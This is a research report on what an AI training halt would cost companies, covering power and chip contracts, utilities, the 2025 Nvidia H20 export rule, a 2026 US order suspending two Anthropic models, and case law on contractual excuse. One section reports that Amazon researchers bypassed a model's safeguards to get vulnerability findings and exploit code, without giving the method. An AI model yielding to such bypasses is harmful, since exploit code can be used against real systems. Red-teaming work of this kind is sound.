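### Anthropic's twenty-year power terms

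Some of Anthropic's dedicated power and data center arrangements have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise every year. Global Data Center Hub, citing the prospectus, reports that the arrangements include take-or-pay payments for computing and fuel costs with no cap. As a hypothetical example, if the fixed payments on a 100-megawatt site started at $30 million a year and rose by 2 percent annually, Anthropic would owe almost $44 million in the twentieth year, even if the site were idle.

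Some of the planned sites will generate electricity from gas on the premises. Anthropic will pay for the fuel, so its costs will rise if gas prices do. According to the prospectus passage quoted in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026), the company expects more competition for gas and pipeline space as other data centers also generate power from gas on site.

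A halt would reduce the risk from gas prices, because idle generators burn no gas. At a hypothetical fuel cost of $40 per megawatt-hour, idling the 100-megawatt site would save $35 million a year, or $70 million if the price of gas doubled. The saving would be smaller if the fuel contracts required minimum purchases or if Anthropic had to keep paying for pipeline space. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports that Anthropic must cover related charges as well as the fuel.

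Selling the unused electricity would be harder for Anthropic than for Amazon. On-site generators need a grid connection that can carry power out, and developers often choose on-site power because they can't get a large connection quickly. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that on-site gas will supply about 2.5 gigawatts, or a quarter of Anthropic's contracted power. It found that 80 percent of this on-site capacity is simple turbines and engines, which use more fuel than modern gas plants. Even with a good connection, these generators would probably earn money only when electricity was expensive.

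Anthropic might do better by selling the generators. In September 2026 it agreed to take over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators from OnePWR Solutions for $3.4 billion, according to the Financial Times report that Hong cites. That is $200 million per 100 megawatts. OnePWR had ordered the generators from Caterpillar and found a buyer before they were available. Anthropic could try the same, though it would probably find fewer buyers in a joint halt.

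Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of payments under the power purchase contract of a colocation provider, a company that runs buildings where other firms, including Anthropic, keep their computers. The guarantee would cost Anthropic nothing as long as it kept paying the provider during a halt and the provider kept paying for its power. If Anthropic stopped paying its rent, the provider might default on the power contract, and the electricity supplier could then bill Anthropic for the provider's electricity.

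That bill would depend partly on the market price of power. If the supplier could resell the power, its loss would be roughly the gap between the contract and market prices. At the earlier contract price of $75 and market price of $50, the loss on a 1,000-megawatt contract would be $219 million a year, so Anthropic's guarantee would cover a little over two years. If a joint halt pushed the market price down to $30, the guarantee would cover about 15 months.

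Anthropic has also made a broader public pledge to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centers, including the cost of new grid equipment. A halt would reduce demand for power and so remove one reason for prices to rise, but the lines already built would remain. Local customers could fairly expect Anthropic to keep paying for them, though a public pledge may be much harder to enforce than a minimum bill.

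### Why utilities and their customers would care when a halt ends

Utilities spread the cost of lines and power stations over their customers. If a data center stops paying its share, regulators must either raise other customers' bills or make the utility's shareholders take the loss. A minimum bill keeps most of that money coming in, but it may not cover the full share.

At the invented Ohio rate, delivering power to the 4,000 megawatts of load that AEP Ohio had already agreed to connect would cost $480 million a year. If all of that load went idle, AEP Ohio would be $72 million short each year if every customer paid an 85 percent minimum, and $168 million short with a 65 percent minimum. Some of those customers probably fall under the older terms, since the new tariff largely exempts existing data centers, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*. The gap would grow if any customers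 defaulted and their collateral ran out.

A utility would therefore want the data centers it serves to start drawing power again. It might also want to keep expanding, since regulated utilities generally earn a return on what they build. Entergy would have a strong interest in a halt ending before Meta reconsidered the seven additional plants.

Regulators would also have reasons to hope the halt ended early. Louisiana's commissioners are elected, and few would want to tell voters that their bills were rising to pay for a power station that nobody needed. The commissioners have no authority over AI training, but they and the utilities could lobby the officials who do.

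A joint halt would leave more electricity for everyone else and might lower its market price. Households whose bills follow the market could then save money, but customers of a utility with expensive new plants might pay more. Those who opposed Entergy's plants would probably rather see Meta or Entergy cover the cost than campaign for training to resume.

Utilities, like Oracle, don't need training specifically, and a factory could use some of the power instead. Utilities that serve remote training campuses would gain the most if training resumed, because it may be hard to find other users for those sites.

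Most of these contracts would probably keep utilities' income fairly steady for the first year of a halt, as long as the customers stayed solvent. Utilities and regulators would have more reason to press for an end to the halt if customers began missing payments, or if long contracts were about to expire with no sign of renewal.

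## Two government orders: Nvidia's H20 chips and Anthropic's suspended models

Twice in fourteen months, the US government abruptly cut off part of an AI company's sales. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a license before selling its H20 chip to China. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two strongest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Both companies lost sales while still owing their suppliers, as many companies would in a training halt. Neither order was a training halt, though, because both companies could go on developing new products.

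### A chip made for one country

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay within earlier US limits on chip exports. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip there. Nvidia said in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that the rule gave it no grace period to sell its inventory, and that the H20 had no market outside China.

Nvidia first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but it recorded $4.5 billion for the quarter ending April 27 because it had found other uses for some of the materials.

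| Effect of the H20 rule | Amount |
|---|---|
| H20 sales in the quarter before the rule took effect | $4.6 billion |
| H20 sales Nvidia could not complete that quarter | $2.5 billion |
| Further sales it expected to lose the next quarter | $8 billion |
| Charge for inventory and purchase obligations | $4.5 billion |

Nvidia (2025) attributed the whole charge to excess inventory, meaning chips and parts it already had, and purchase obligations for supplies it had ordered and still had to pay for. It gave one figure for the two together. The charge records both losses at once, even though the cash may leave the company months apart.

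Adding the charge to the lost sales would overstate the rule's cost to Nvidia, since the company would have paid for those supplies anyway. The cost was the lost revenue, which Nvidia estimated at about $10.5 billion over two quarters, minus whatever it saved by making fewer H20s afterward.

Nvidia could easily afford the loss because customers elsewhere wanted more of its other chips. Its revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion, up 69 percent from a year earlier, and rose again to $46.7 billion in the next quarter. The charge reduced its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, from 71.3 percent to 61.0 percent. But Nvidia's shares rose more than 4 percent in after-hours trading on the day it reported these results, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang decries US export curbs*.

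### How Nvidia won its licenses and lost its customers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly criticized the rule but took care to praise President Trump. "He has a vision. And I trust him," Huang told an analyst in May 2025. Huang also argued that the restrictions would push Chinese developers toward Chinese chips.

In July 2025, shortly after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the change to trade talks over rare earths, metals whose export China had restricted. In August, officials said they expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent.

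Nvidia's H20 sales hardly recovered. The Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. According to Alpha Spread's summary of Nvidia's investor call that November, Chinese orders had fallen short of expectations, and Nvidia assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its forecast.

Nvidia eventually found a buyer outside China for about $650 million of H20s. It then reversed $180 million of the charge, having slightly underestimated what the stock was worth elsewhere. A company left with idle chips in a halt might also find a buyer eventually, though perhaps too late to help with that year's bills.

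Losing customers may do more lasting harm. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), the trade researcher Martin Chorzempa says export controls always "encourage the development of alternative suppliers." Customers who left during a partial halt might likewise not return when training resumed, which could leave the companies that halted still short of revenue.

### Nvidia's $279 billion of supply commitments

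Nvidia has far more on order now than it did in 2025. Manufacturing Dive reports that its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter ending July 26, 2026. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies to make them and supply the memory. Those suppliers need months to make a chip and years to build a factory, so Nvidia often has to order before it knows how much it will sell.

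Many of these orders are non-cancelable, so Nvidia must pay even if it no longer needs the goods. Suppose a chipmaker has $10 billion of parts on order and can use only $6 billion of them after a halt. It still pays $10 billion, and it records a $4 billion loss as soon as it expects not to use the rest. The suppliers might agree to deliver later or to accept an order for different parts, but they would be giving up money the chipmaker owes them.

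The 2025 charge equaled about 63 percent of the H20 sales that Nvidia would have made in one quarter without the rule. Nvidia's commitments in July 2026 were $279 billion, nearly three times its revenue for the quarter, which was $96.2 billion according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. If its gross margin was about 75 percent, its products cost around $24 billion to make that quarter, and the commitments would cover almost three years of production at that rate.

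Nvidia is growing fast and presumably expects to use the supplies much sooner. But if a joint halt cut its sales in half, using them all would take nearly six years. Nvidia releases new designs much more often than that, and parts for the old ones would lose their value, so it would have to write off a good deal. Writing off a tenth of the commitments would cost $28 billion, about six times the H20 charge, and writing off half would cost $140 billion.

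The H20 was harder to resell than most of Nvidia's current chips. The company's main chips have buyers in many countries and can run inference as well as training. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August 2026 that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least early 2028. With supply that short, Nvidia could easily resell chips that one company gave up. But if companies halted training together, those that wanted chips for inference might use their idle training chips before buying more.

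Nvidia might also lose money if the price of its supplies fell. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected prices to rise further in 2027. A halt would reduce demand for memory and could bring prices down sharply. If Nvidia had agreed to fixed prices, it would then pay more than the market price, even for memory it could use.

Nvidia also faces risk beyond its obligations to suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia has guaranteed as much as $108.5 billion of other companies' obligations. Most of this supports a campus SB Energy is developing in Ohio, which will house Nvidia computing leased to OpenAI. Another $3.5 billion backs the leases of smaller cloud companies. Nvidia also has $29 billion of agreements to rent computing from cloud providers and has announced nearly $50 billion of investments in frontier AI companies.

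The $108.5 billion is a maximum. If OpenAI stopped training, Nvidia would not have to pay on the Ohio guarantee as long as OpenAI and the developer met their obligations. But if OpenAI ran out of money in a long joint halt, Nvidia could face claims on the guarantee while it was losing chip sales and paying for parts it didn't need. Its shares in AI companies would probably lose value too. Nvidia would be under far more pressure than in 2025, when it lost one product in one country and lobbied hard to get it back.

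### How the government's order took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable, which has stronger safeguards, was for general use, and Mythos was for a small group of organizations working on defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States.

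The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even within the United States. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from Anthropic.

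Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. The order was aimed only at foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions," LBC reported.

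The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that older and weaker models could do the same.

The suspension ended in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
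| June 12 | The government issues the order and Anthropic disables the models |
| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos to some US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores general access to Fable |

The controls lasted 18 days. The first partial approval covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export the models (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

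Anthropic could still train new models throughout the suspension. The order may have slowed its research a little, because the company used Claude to write much of its code and foreign employees lost access to the two models. Anthropic had said that month that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its software. Foreign employees could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and other older models.

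### What the suspension cost Anthropic

Anthropic gave no figure for lost revenue in its June statements. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day, so it could have lost at most roughly $2.3 billion over the 18 days. The real loss was probably far smaller, because customers could still use its other models.

The timing also limited the loss. Axios reports that Anthropic had planned to include the new models in paid subscriptions for two weeks before charging extra for them. AI companies often subsidize an expensive new model this way to win users. When Fable returned, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that most paid plans would include some use of it until July 7. The extra charges to subscribers therefore started about two weeks late, and for much of the suspension subscribers would have paid little or nothing extra anyway. Other customers paid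 by usage from the first day, and Anthropic lost whatever they would have spent on Fable beyond their spending on its older models.

Anthropic's total revenue kept growing quickly, from an annualized $47 billion in mid-May to more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. It might have grown faster without the suspension. The suspension probably did not cause the third-quarter operating loss, because almost all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, which was profitable. Rijo attributes the loss to short-term computing.

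Anthropic's customers also had fewer alternatives, because the government had asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Both companies could still offer their earlier models, but the restrictions on both made the episode a little like a joint halt. The growth in Anthropic's revenue is therefore weaker evidence of what would happen if it halted alone.

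The suspension does not appear to have changed what Anthropic paid for computing. Its minimum payments to Google and Amazon had already begun, and it did not mention any relief from suppliers in either of its June statements. It may not have needed any, because it could use the same chips to serve its older models. Suppliers were still willing to sign large new contracts with Anthropic after June 30.

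Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that such government actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm," according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned of "material revenue losses," but that warning concerns an earlier dispute. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that Anthropic told a court the dispute put billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk. Its revenue still more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, perhaps partly because a judge blocked the main measures in late March.

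*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the dispute could still lead customers to delay purchases or ask for more protection in their contracts. If customers asked for the right to end their contracts whenever the government restricted a model, Anthropic would find it harder to secure the fixed, multi-year revenue it wants to set against its computing bills.

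The suspension may also have lowered investors' expectations. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ran its model of Anthropic's finances before and after the government lifted the controls. Its median forecast of Anthropic's value stayed near $1.1 trillion, but its pessimistic forecast rose from about $627 billion to $720 billion. Its latest plausible date for the public offering moved from April 2028 into 2027. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest that the suspension mattered to investors mainly because it might have lasted much longer.

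### A supplier that reported its customer

Amazon had a lot to lose from the suspension. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. According to media reports, Amazon nevertheless took its researchers' findings to the White House.

Amazon may have been genuinely worried about the model, and it may not have expected the government to react so strongly. Anthropic's minimum payments also gave Amazon some protection. Still, the episode is evidence that a supplier will not always put its investment first and oppose restrictions on an AI company.

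Anthropic and Amazon kept working together. They reviewed the report together during the suspension, and Anthropic then named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in drafting a common scale for rating the severity of such bypasses. Despite any resentment, Anthropic still depended on Amazon for computing, and leaving would have been very expensive.

### Why the government changed course

Neither company was close to running out of money, so financial distress can't explain why the government relented. Money still played a part, because Nvidia wanted to keep a large market and the government stood to collect a share of the sales. Lutnick's remarks suggest that the trade talks mattered too. The $4.5 billion charge probably mattered least, since Nvidia had already taken the loss and the licenses could recover only part of it.

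In Anthropic's case, the official reason was that the company had dealt with the security problem. Lutnick wrote that it had worked with the government "to address risks associated with the Covered Models" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and said that it stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. However, the classifier would also block harmless coding requests more often.

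Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share information about serious bypasses, and set aside staff and a significant amount of computing for joint research. Bove points out that an open conflict with the government could have hindered the company's public offering. Anthropic therefore had a financial reason to settle quickly, though that reason had more to do with selling shares than with paying for idle chips.

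It is hard to tell whether the new classifier or these promises mattered more to the government. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic said, blocking that technique on Fable made little difference to public safety. The government may have cared more about the promise to test future models before release. It may also have worried that a long suspension would drive foreign customers to Chinese models.

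A company ordered to halt training could also lobby, as Nvidia did, or offer the government something in return, perhaps well before its cash ran low. Anthropic could fix a specific bypass in about two weeks, but if the government barred training until researchers had made much more progress on alignment, no single company could promise to meet that condition by a certain date. The company would still have to pay for computing in the meantime.

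## Two court rulings on whether a government order excuses payment

A company under a government order to halt training might also ask a court to release it from its contracts. American courts rarely agree. In 1944 California's highest court held a car dealer to a lease after the government restricted car sales. In 1985, however, a federal appeals court excused a potash mine from paying for natural gas it had stopped using because of a pollution rule. The mine won largely because of one clause in its contract.

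### A car dealer in wartime

In August 1941, William Murphy leased a site on Wilshire Boulevard in Beverly Hills for five years. The lease allowed him to sell and service new cars there and to sell gasoline, but little else. On January 1, 1942, a few weeks after the United States entered the Second World War, the federal government stopped the sale of new cars. By January 20 it had relaxed the ban to allow sales to the military and other priority buyers.

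According to the Supreme Court of California's *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), the landlords let Murphy sublet the site or use it for any lawful business, and offered to lower the rent if the dealership couldn't make a profit. Murphy moved out anyway. The landlords found new tenants and sued for the unpaid rent.

Murphy's defense was frustration of purpose, which applies when a party can still do what it promised, but an unexpected event has destroyed the contract's value to that party. In the classic example, the 1903 English case *Krell v. Henry*, a man rented rooms to watch King Edward VII's coronation procession. The king fell ill, officials postponed the procession, and the court excused the man from paying the rest of the rent.

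The California court rejected Murphy's defense partly because it found the risk foreseeable. Congress had given the president power to allocate materials for defense more than a year before the lease, and the public was already rushing to buy cars before they became scarce. "If it was foreseeable there should have been provision for it in the contract," Justice Roger Traynor wrote.

The court also held that the site still had value. Murphy estimated that new cars had made up 90 percent of the business there, but dealers could still sell some new cars, and Murphy was doing so at another location. A law that merely makes a tenant's business less profitable does not release the tenant from a lease.

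Traynor contrasted two cases from Prohibition. A tenant whose lease allowed only a saloon no longer had to pay rent when alcohol became illegal. Another tenant, whose lease allowed a saloon and a cigar store, had to keep paying because it could still sell cigars.

### A potash mine and its gas bill

International Minerals ran a potash mine and processing plant in New Mexico. In 1972 it signed a take-or-pay contract with Llano, a gas pipeline company. The contract required International Minerals to pay at the end of the year for any shortfall if it took less than an average of about 4,800 million British thermal units of gas a day.

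In December 1978 the state limited the dust that the plant's gas-fired evaporators could emit. The evaporators used about 60 percent of the plant's gas. International Minerals looked at several ways to clean up or replace them and found technical problems with each. It eventually switched to a chemical process that didn't need evaporators, and for the last 18 months of its gas contract it took less than the minimum amount.

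A trial court ordered International Minerals to pay Llano about $3.4 million, even though Llano had been able to sell the unused gas elsewhere at a higher price. The Tenth Circuit reversed that decision in *International Minerals and Chemical Corporation v. Llano Incorporated* (1985).

The contract's force majeure clause covered "interference of civil and/or military authorities," but the appeals judges held that it didn't excuse the payment. International Minerals had not properly explained to Llano why it was using less gas. It had also promised either to take the gas or to pay for it. The judges wrote that the clause would at most excuse the company from its duty to "take," not its duty to "pay," since the pollution rule did not prevent it from paying.

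The company avoided payment under a separate clause, which required an appropriate adjustment to the minimum if the buyer was "unable to receive gas" for reasons beyond the parties' reasonable control. The judges read "unable" to mean that taking the gas had become impracticable, or possible only with extreme difficulty or expense. A literal reading would never have helped a buyer, who could always take the gas and vent it into the air. The plant had no suitable way to obey the rule and keep the evaporators running, so the company owed nothing for the gas it did not take.

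Llano also objected that International Minerals had complied years before the final deadline. The judges replied that they did not want to encourage stalling. A company can lose its excuse if it causes or colludes in the government's action, but International Minerals had only taken part in the rulemaking and argued for a second way to comply.

### What a company would have to prove

Together, the two rulings cover the three main defenses that a company might try.

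| Defense | What the company must prove | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration of purpose | An event it could not reasonably have foreseen destroyed all or nearly all of the contract's value to it | Usually an end to the contract |
| Impracticability | An unexpected event made its own promise impossible to keep, or extremely difficult or costly | Release from that promise |
| Force majeure clause | The clause covers the event, the event caused the failure, and the company gave proper notice | Whatever the clause provides, which may only be more time |

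Impracticability is the hardest defense for an AI company to use, because the company has usually promised to pay money, and a ban on training would not make it illegal to pay Oracle or Amazon.

Many businesses also choose New York law for their contracts, and New York courts are especially strict about excusing a party from performing. *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse* (Johnston, 2025) found 195 New York cases that cited the state's leading 1987 ruling on impossibility. The court excused a party in only one of them, and it did so because keeping the contract would have broken a court order in a family dispute.

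New York judges read force majeure clauses narrowly and generally require the clause to name the type of event that occurred. Delaware judges are more willing to apply broad wording, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* (2026). But even in Delaware, a cinema operator with a broad clause had to pay rent after the government shut the mall it was in.

### Rent payable in all events

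A landlord can also require the tenant to pay whatever happens, even if the tenant can't use the property. Lawyers call this a hell-or-high-water clause. American commercial law applies a similar rule to many business equipment leases financed by a third party, once the customer has accepted the equipment. That rule may cover some chip leases.

Data center lenders rely on tenants' promises to pay rent. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) explains that a data center bond can get an investment-grade rating if a financially strong hyperscaler either leases the site or guarantees the lease of an unrated tenant. If the tenant could stop paying whenever a government banned training, investors would probably demand a higher interest rate.

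A landlord can get much of the same protection by excluding payments from the force majeure clause. Fitness International, a gym operator, had signed leases with this exclusion in California and Minnesota. When governors closed gyms in 2020, it argued that it owed no rent for the months its gyms were closed.

Fitness International lost in both states. In *SVAP III Poway Crossings, LLC v. Fitness International, LLC* (2023), the California Court of Appeal upheld a judgment against the company for about $520,000 in unpaid rent. The court reasoned that the company still had possession of the premises and that the government's closure orders had not stopped it from paying. The court also found that a closure of several months did not destroy the value of a lease lasting more than 23 years.

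A tenant that can afford its rent may have particular trouble getting out of paying it. Stone Brewing's Napa site lost money during the pandemic, but JD Supra reports that the company admitted it could, as a whole, pay the rent. The court held that the lease's force majeure clause didn't apply. By the same reasoning, Meta could hardly avoid paying rent on an idle campus while its advertising business was making large profits. A poorer company might not be excused either, since the gym leases also ruled out lack of funds as an excuse.

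Loan agreements can be equally strict. Johnston describes a borrower that blamed its default on a Chinese policy change that had delayed income from a toll road. The court enforced the debt because the contract counted a missed payment as a default even if a government order had caused it.

Courts differ more over temporary closures. In California, frustration ends a contract outright, so a tenant who wants to keep the lease can't use it to skip a few months' rent. In *Fitness International, LLC vs. City Center Ventures, LLC* (2024), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that temporary frustration can suspend payments. The tenant must make the suspended payments when the closure ends, unless the delay has made payment "materially more burdensome."

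English courts once refused to apply frustration to leases. In *National Carriers v. Panalpina* (1981), the House of Lords accepted that frustration could end a lease in rare cases. But it still made a company pay rent on a warehouse it couldn't use because the local council had closed the access road for about 20 months. The lease ran for ten years, so most of its value survived.

Some legal scholars think American courts are too reluctant to excuse parties from their contracts. Johnston disagrees, arguing that firms invest more when they can rely on each other's promises, and that a party who wants an exit can pay for one when it signs. David Hoffman and Cathy Hwang, however, suggest that courts should refuse to enforce contracts whose performance would harm outsiders. An AI company might use their argument to justify refusing to train a model it thought dangerous, but it would be a weak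 reason not to pay rent, since paying for idle chips endangers nobody.

### Whether anyone could call a halt unforeseeable

An AI company that pleaded frustration would have to explain why it had not foreseen a halt. In March 2023, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. Anthropic's first safety policy, published later that year, provided for temporary pauses.

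Governments have also been intervening in related areas. Financier Worldwide's *Gigawatts and gridlock* counts more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026. New York's July moratorium was the first statewide one, according to Kilpatrick Townsend.

Quinn Emanuel advises parties resisting a force majeure claim to check the other side's board papers and public disclosures for evidence that it knew about the risk. Anthropic's prospectus, which warns of further government restrictions, would be an obvious place to look. The date of the contract also matters. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon began in May 2026, three years after the open letter, so Amazon could fairly argue that Anthropic had time to ask for an exit clause.

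Anthropic's best reply might be that calls for a halt are different from a law. Congress had passed the law that allowed rationing before Murphy signed the lease, whereas the AI shutdown power that members of Congress sought in July 2026 was only a proposal. A judge might find this persuasive for a contract from 2025, but the argument would weaken if Congress passed such a law and companies kept signing contracts without an exit clause.

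A company might not have to win this argument if its force majeure clause expressly covered orders to stop training and reduced its payments. Many courts would apply such a clause even if the order was foreseeable.

### Which payments would survive

These are the likely results under US law for contracts without a special exit for AI halts.

| Payment | Ban on training only | Ban on running the chips | Voluntary halt |
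|---|---|---|---|
| Rent on a data center building | Due | Probably due, perhaps after a delay | Due |
| Chip lease payable in all events | Due | Due | Due |
| Minimum payments for cloud computing | Due, unless a clause adjusts the minimum | Doubtful | Due |
| Minimum bill for electricity | Due | Probably due | Due |
| Loan payments | Due | Due | Due |

A ban on training that left inference legal would resemble the limits on car sales. An AI company could still use its chips to serve customers, so the contracts would keep some of their value. The company might still have to pay even if training accounted for most of its computing, since Murphy lost even though the restricted business had made up 90 percent of sales.

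A supplier could strengthen its position by letting the AI company resell its computing, as Murphy's landlords did with their property. The supplier might give up little by doing this in a joint halt, when few buyers would want the chips. The argument for release would be strongest for a remote campus suited only to training, because it would be more like the saloon than the cigar store. But many remote campuses could still run coding agents.

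Anthropic might get some relief from a clause like the one in the mine's contract, since its minimums at Google and Amazon allow certain adjustments. Suppose one of these adjustments reduced the minimum when Anthropic couldn't use the computing for reasons beyond its control. In the earlier example, Anthropic would then owe Amazon only for the $7 billion of computing it used, without the extra $4 billion. Amazon would presumably argue that Anthropic could use the remaining computing for inference.

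A ban on running the chips at all would give customers a much better case. CaseBriefsCo's *20TH Century Lites, Inc., v. Goodman* describes a California drive-in restaurant that rented neon signs in 1941. In August 1942 the federal government banned outdoor neon lighting at night. The restaurant stopped paying, and the court excused it under the legal doctrine of frustration.

A cloud provider under such a ban couldn't legally supply the computing it had sold. Its customer could argue that it owed nothing for a service the provider couldn't deliver, unless the contract required payment anyway. If that argument succeeded, the provider would bear the loss. Oracle, for example, might lose OpenAI's payments but still owe its landlords, who had delivered the buildings as promised. Foreign owners of a data center might have a claim against the government under an investment treaty, as WilmerHale's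 *Data Centers in Dispute* (2026) explains, but that wouldn't cancel their debts to lenders.

The length of the ban would also matter. A one-year ban would take up a fifth of a five-year computing contract but less than 7 percent of a 15-year lease. An indefinite ban would make it easier to argue that a lease had lost nearly all of its value.

Even a delay in payment could keep a company in business. In the earlier example of a full shutdown, the company's cash of 4 lasted six months. If a court suspended its fixed payments of 7 a year during a one-year ban, the company would pay only its other costs of 1 and have 3 left at the end. It would then owe the missed 7 as it was trying to restart, so it would need a loan or a payment plan.

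A company that halted voluntarily would have almost no legal excuse for not paying. Quinn Emanuel cites a 2001 New York case in which a manufacturer closed its plant because environmental rules had made it expensive to run. The court refused to treat the closure as force majeure. Losing customers during the halt probably wouldn't excuse the company either. In a later take-or-pay case reported by Justia, the court ruled against a gas buyer that had argued weak demand counted as force majeure.

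A halt at the government's request would fall between a voluntary halt and an ordered one. The Tenth Circuit noted that another court had excused an aircraft maker's late delivery of airliners after the company agreed to government requests to put military equipment first during the Vietnam War. An AI company would therefore be wise to get any halt request in writing. Its suppliers might accuse it of inviting the request, especially if, like Anthropic, it had publicly called for a way to arrange a pause. The mine's role in the pollution rule suggests that a company's taking part in policymaking would not count as collusion, but privately asking for an order so that it could escape a contract might well.

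Claiming force majeure is also risky. Quinn Emanuel warns that if the claim fails, a court may treat the notice as a refusal to perform, which could let the supplier end the contract and seek damages. A company that halted alone during a chip shortage could then lose computing capacity it would need when it resumed training.

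## Take-or-pay failures in nuclear power and natural gas in the 1980s

A buyer bound by a take-or-pay contract may end up paying much less than the contract requires. In the 1980s, two American industries owed large sums for energy that their customers no longer wanted. In the Pacific Northwest, 88 utilities had agreed to pay for two nuclear plants even if neither ever ran. Gas pipeline companies across the country had agreed to take gas, or pay for it anyway, at prices that were by then well above the market price.

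### Two plants and 88 buyers

The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) was a public agency that built power stations for local utilities. It could not levy taxes, so it raised money by selling bonds. In the early 1970s it began three nuclear plants with the backing of the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells electricity from the region's dams. It then planned two more, projects 4 and 5, without that backing.

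Bonneville encouraged utilities to join, and in June 1976 it warned them that it could not meet their future needs. Several utilities later called that warning a strong factor in their decision, according to *Bonneville Power Administration And Rural Electrification Administration Actions And Activities Affecting Utility* (1982), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

All 88 utilities signed the same agreement, in which each bought a share of the electricity, "if any," that the plants could produce. Each promised to pay its share of the costs, including payments on the bonds, "whether or not any of the Projects are completed, operable or operating," as quoted in the Supreme Court of Washington's *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* (1983). A utility could not withhold payment even if WPPSS broke its own promises.

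The utilities would start paying when the plants were finished or in 1988, whichever came first. If WPPSS terminated the projects, payments would begin one year after the termination. Until payments began, WPPSS sold new bonds even to pay the interest on its old ones.

The SEC's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988) describes how the plan failed. WPPSS originally expected the two plants to cost $2.25 billion, but by May 1981 its estimate was almost $12 billion. Planners also overestimated demand. In 1974 they forecast that the region would use an average of 18,257 megawatts in 1980–81, but it used 14,830. The difference was about twice the expected output of the two plants combined.

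### Did the debt delay the stop?

If the projects were terminated, the utilities would have had to start paying several years earlier. In July 1981, Sitzer estimated in *Washington Public Power Supply System* that they might owe $187.9 million in debt service as early as fiscal 1984, plus $750 million or more to wind up the projects. Sitzer was an analyst at Merrill Lynch, one of the banks that had sold the bonds.

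The utilities had begun to discuss cancellation privately nine months earlier. At a committee meeting in October 1980, one member raised it as an option. Another warned that publicity "could affect your bond rating on the very next issue." The committee left the discussion out of its minutes, and WPPSS did not tell investors about it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1980 | The utilities' committee privately discusses delay, sale and cancellation |
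| December 1980 and March 1981 | WPPSS sells another $400 million of bonds |
| May 1981 | WPPSS's managing director recommends a pause in construction |
| July 1981 | WPPSS raises $100 million by transferring fuel contracts and spare parts to a plant that Bonneville supports |
| November and December 1981 | Utilities and industrial companies lend $60 million while WPPSS seeks money to mothball the plants |
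| January 22, 1982 | WPPSS terminates both projects |

The debt probably delayed the decision by at least a few months. According to the SEC, some utilities supported further borrowing partly because of the cost of termination. The two bond sales after the October meeting added almost a fifth of the total debt. Public discussion of cancellation might have ended those sales and forced an earlier stop.

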